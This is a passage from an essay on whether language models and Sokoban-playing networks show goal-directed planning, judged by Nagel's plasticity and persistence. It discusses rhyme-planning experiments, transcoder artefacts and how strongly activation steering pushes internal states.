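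That pattern still differs from what grammar or word association alone would produce. Grammar requires "like a" to lead to a noun, but it doesn't aim the line at any particular ending. A state that simply made rabbit-related words more likely would favour "hop" and "bounce" wherever the line had got to. The fraction in the formula, however, depends on the words already written, so if the line takes a bad turn, the words that could bring it back to "rabbit" gain the most. A network that follows the formula should therefore reach its target by different routes and recover when something pushes it off course.

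### Many routes to one end

Ernest Nagel defined goal-directedness by these two abilities. As Okasha explains, Nagel called the first plasticity, which means that the system can reach its goal from different starting points and by different paths. The second is persistence, which means that the system adjusts internally to stay on course when something disturbs it. Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which the body keeps at about 90%.

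A marble in a bowl seems to have both properties. It rolls to the bottom from any side, and it rolls back if you nudge it. Nagel didn't want to say that the marble has a goal, so he added a condition called orthogonality, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Roughly, the part of the system that compensates has to be able to vary independently of the disturbance. The marble doesn't meet this condition because the force that brings it back depends entirely on where the nudge left it.

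Haiku shows some plasticity. With "green" injected, it followed a line about moonlight with "Upon the meadow's verdant green", one about rain with "And all the world is wet and green", and one about boxes of books with "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". Mentioning a meadow leads naturally to "green", but in the other two lines the model could have added "and green" at the last moment. The same doubt applies to the 500 resampled versions of the carrot couplet, because random sampling produces varied lines anyway. Variety counts as plasticity only if the earlier words help the model reach the ending.

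The Sokoban networks do better. When Bush and colleagues discouraged a short route, the network pushed the box to its target by a longer one, most of which it had to work out itself. It also planned routes between boxes and targets in levels with five or six boxes, although it had trained only on levels with four. It did so even in levels with no player to push the boxes. In some of those levels, the finished plan later faded, and the researchers can't explain why.

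### Recovery after a disturbance

The Sokoban networks also provide the best evidence of persistence. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the network found another way round in all five published examples. This seems to satisfy Nagel's extra condition as well, because the wall alone didn't force the new route. Taufeeque and colleagues could stop the correction by changing the network's activity at a dead end while leaving the wall in place.

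The same network sometimes kept to its old route when a wall disappeared and opened a shortcut. Bush and colleagues suggest that it treats some routes as complete and stops searching. The old route still reached the target, so this isn't a failure of persistence. The behavior suggests that the network aims to get the box to the target, but not always by the shortest route.

Researchers have yet to run the most useful test on language models, which is to insert words that make "rabbit" an awkward ending. For example, they could let Haiku write "His hunger was like" and then force the next word to be "an". "Rabbit" can't come straight after "an", so the model would have to add a word between them to still end on "rabbit", perhaps writing "an eager rabbit".

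The forced word would not change the "rabbit" state at the line break. But the carrot and the rhyme might lead to "rabbit" anyway, so the researchers would also need a second run with the same forced word but without that state. If 40% of the lines ended in "rabbit" with the state and 10% without it, the state would account for 30 percentage points of the recovery. If the two figures were equal, any recovery would have other causes.

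Jacopin came close to this test by accident. Steering Gemma 2 2B at the line break made "around" the first word in 703 of 720 lines. The model still ended 188 of them with the poem's own rhyme, compared with 220 without steering. One line was "Around the town, she went about." Forcing the first word made the rhyme only somewhat less frequent.

But this is one of the models that seem to choose the rhyme only when they reach it, and the word it has to rhyme with is still in the text. Nagel would probably count this as persistence, because his definition concerns what a system does. On the anticipatory view, it doesn't show a purpose, because no earlier state representing the ending guided the line. The test on Haiku therefore needs the second run, since recovery alone can't show that a represented target caused it.

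### Features that may not be real

Lindsey and colleagues found directions such as the one for "rabbit" with a transcoder, so these directions might belong only to the substitute network built with it. We have assumed so far that they also belong to the original network.

Some of the checks on the Haiku features are weaker than they look. When the researchers suppress a feature, they hold the activations up to a chosen layer at values calculated from the transcoder, so the direct effects on other features before that layer automatically match the diagram. The changes in the lines Haiku wrote are much better evidence, because the method doesn't guarantee them.

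Jacopin's work includes a measurement artefact. An earlier analysis had reported that three rhyme features were active just before the rhyme word, with values of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36, but the code had read the activations from the wrong place in each layer. When read from the right place, all three were exactly zero. The effect of steering also depends heavily on which feature is chosen. In one small Qwen3 model, replacing one plausible feature with another raised the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline.

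Researchers can avoid transcoders by patching whole activations. Jacopin did this in Gemma 2 2B with pairs of poems that were identical up to the line break except for the last word of the third line. Copying every layer's activations at the line break moved the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without copying, a difference that could easily be chance. The activations at the line break differed between the poems, so they carried some trace of the earlier word, but the model didn't use it to choose the rhyme. The transcoder therefore doesn't explain the failure to find a plan in this model.

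The same method gave a positive result in Gemma-3-27B, where Ma and Rui changed the rhyme by copying the whole activation at the line break, without using features. So the general finding that a state at the line break can control a rhyme doesn't depend on a transcoder. The more specific claim about "rabbit" still does, because copying a whole activation moves everything stored at that position and can't show which part of it stands for a word.

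### Pushing harder than the network does

Steering raises a separate worry, because researchers often push a direction much harder than the network ever does.

| Study | Change | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and Rui | Copy in an activation from another rhyme | Natural |
| Bush and colleagues | Add arrows to a Sokoban plan | 1 × the probe's direction |
| Maar and colleagues | Add the difference between two rhyme sounds | 1.5 × the average difference |
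| Hanna and Ameisen | Remove or boost a coming noun | 0 or 5 × normal activity |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Replace one rhyme sound with another | −3 × the old, 7 × the new |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Suppress "rabbit" before "like" | −10 × normal activity |

These multiples aren't comparable, because each multiplies a different quantity. Even the same multiple can mean different things in different models. When Jacopin repeated Maar and colleagues' method, the average difference between two groups of lines was about 29 times as large in Gemma 2 2B as in Llama 3.2 1B. The best strength in Jacopin's own experiments ranged from 1 to 25.

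Stronger steering doesn't always have a stronger effect. In the Sokoban network, weak steering had no effect and very strong steering made success less likely, probably because it produced activity the network had not learned to handle. If any large disturbance could send a box the long way round, the strongest steering should have worked best.

Woodward's test doesn't require an intervention to be natural. If pushing "green" hard changes the line, the state can cause such a change. But a causal relation may hold only over a limited range, so the sceptic can accept that "rabbit" has an influence at ten times its usual strength and deny that it has any at its usual strength.

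To answer this, researchers need interventions that keep the network within its normal range. Copied activations come from ordinary runs, although combining them with the new text may be unusual. In Gemma-3-27B, copying activations at the line break redirected up to 63% of rhymes, while steering at 1.5 times the average difference redirected 85% to 95% over a range of layers. Ma and Rui used different sets of lines for the two tests, so these rates are only roughly comparable. Still, they suggest that the extra strength of steering increases an effect that already exists.

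Setting a feature to zero is also fairly natural, because most features are at zero on any given text. When Hanna and Ameisen did this to the features for the upcoming noun, "an" became less likely, which is good evidence that the noun normally contributes to the choice of article. This method only works on features that are already active. In Jacopin's experiments, the features to be suppressed were inactive at the only position where steering worked, so "suppressing" them meant adding a new push in the opposite direction.

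The "rabbit" features were active at the line break, so researchers with access to Haiku could set them to zero in the same way and measure how far the probability of "like" falls.
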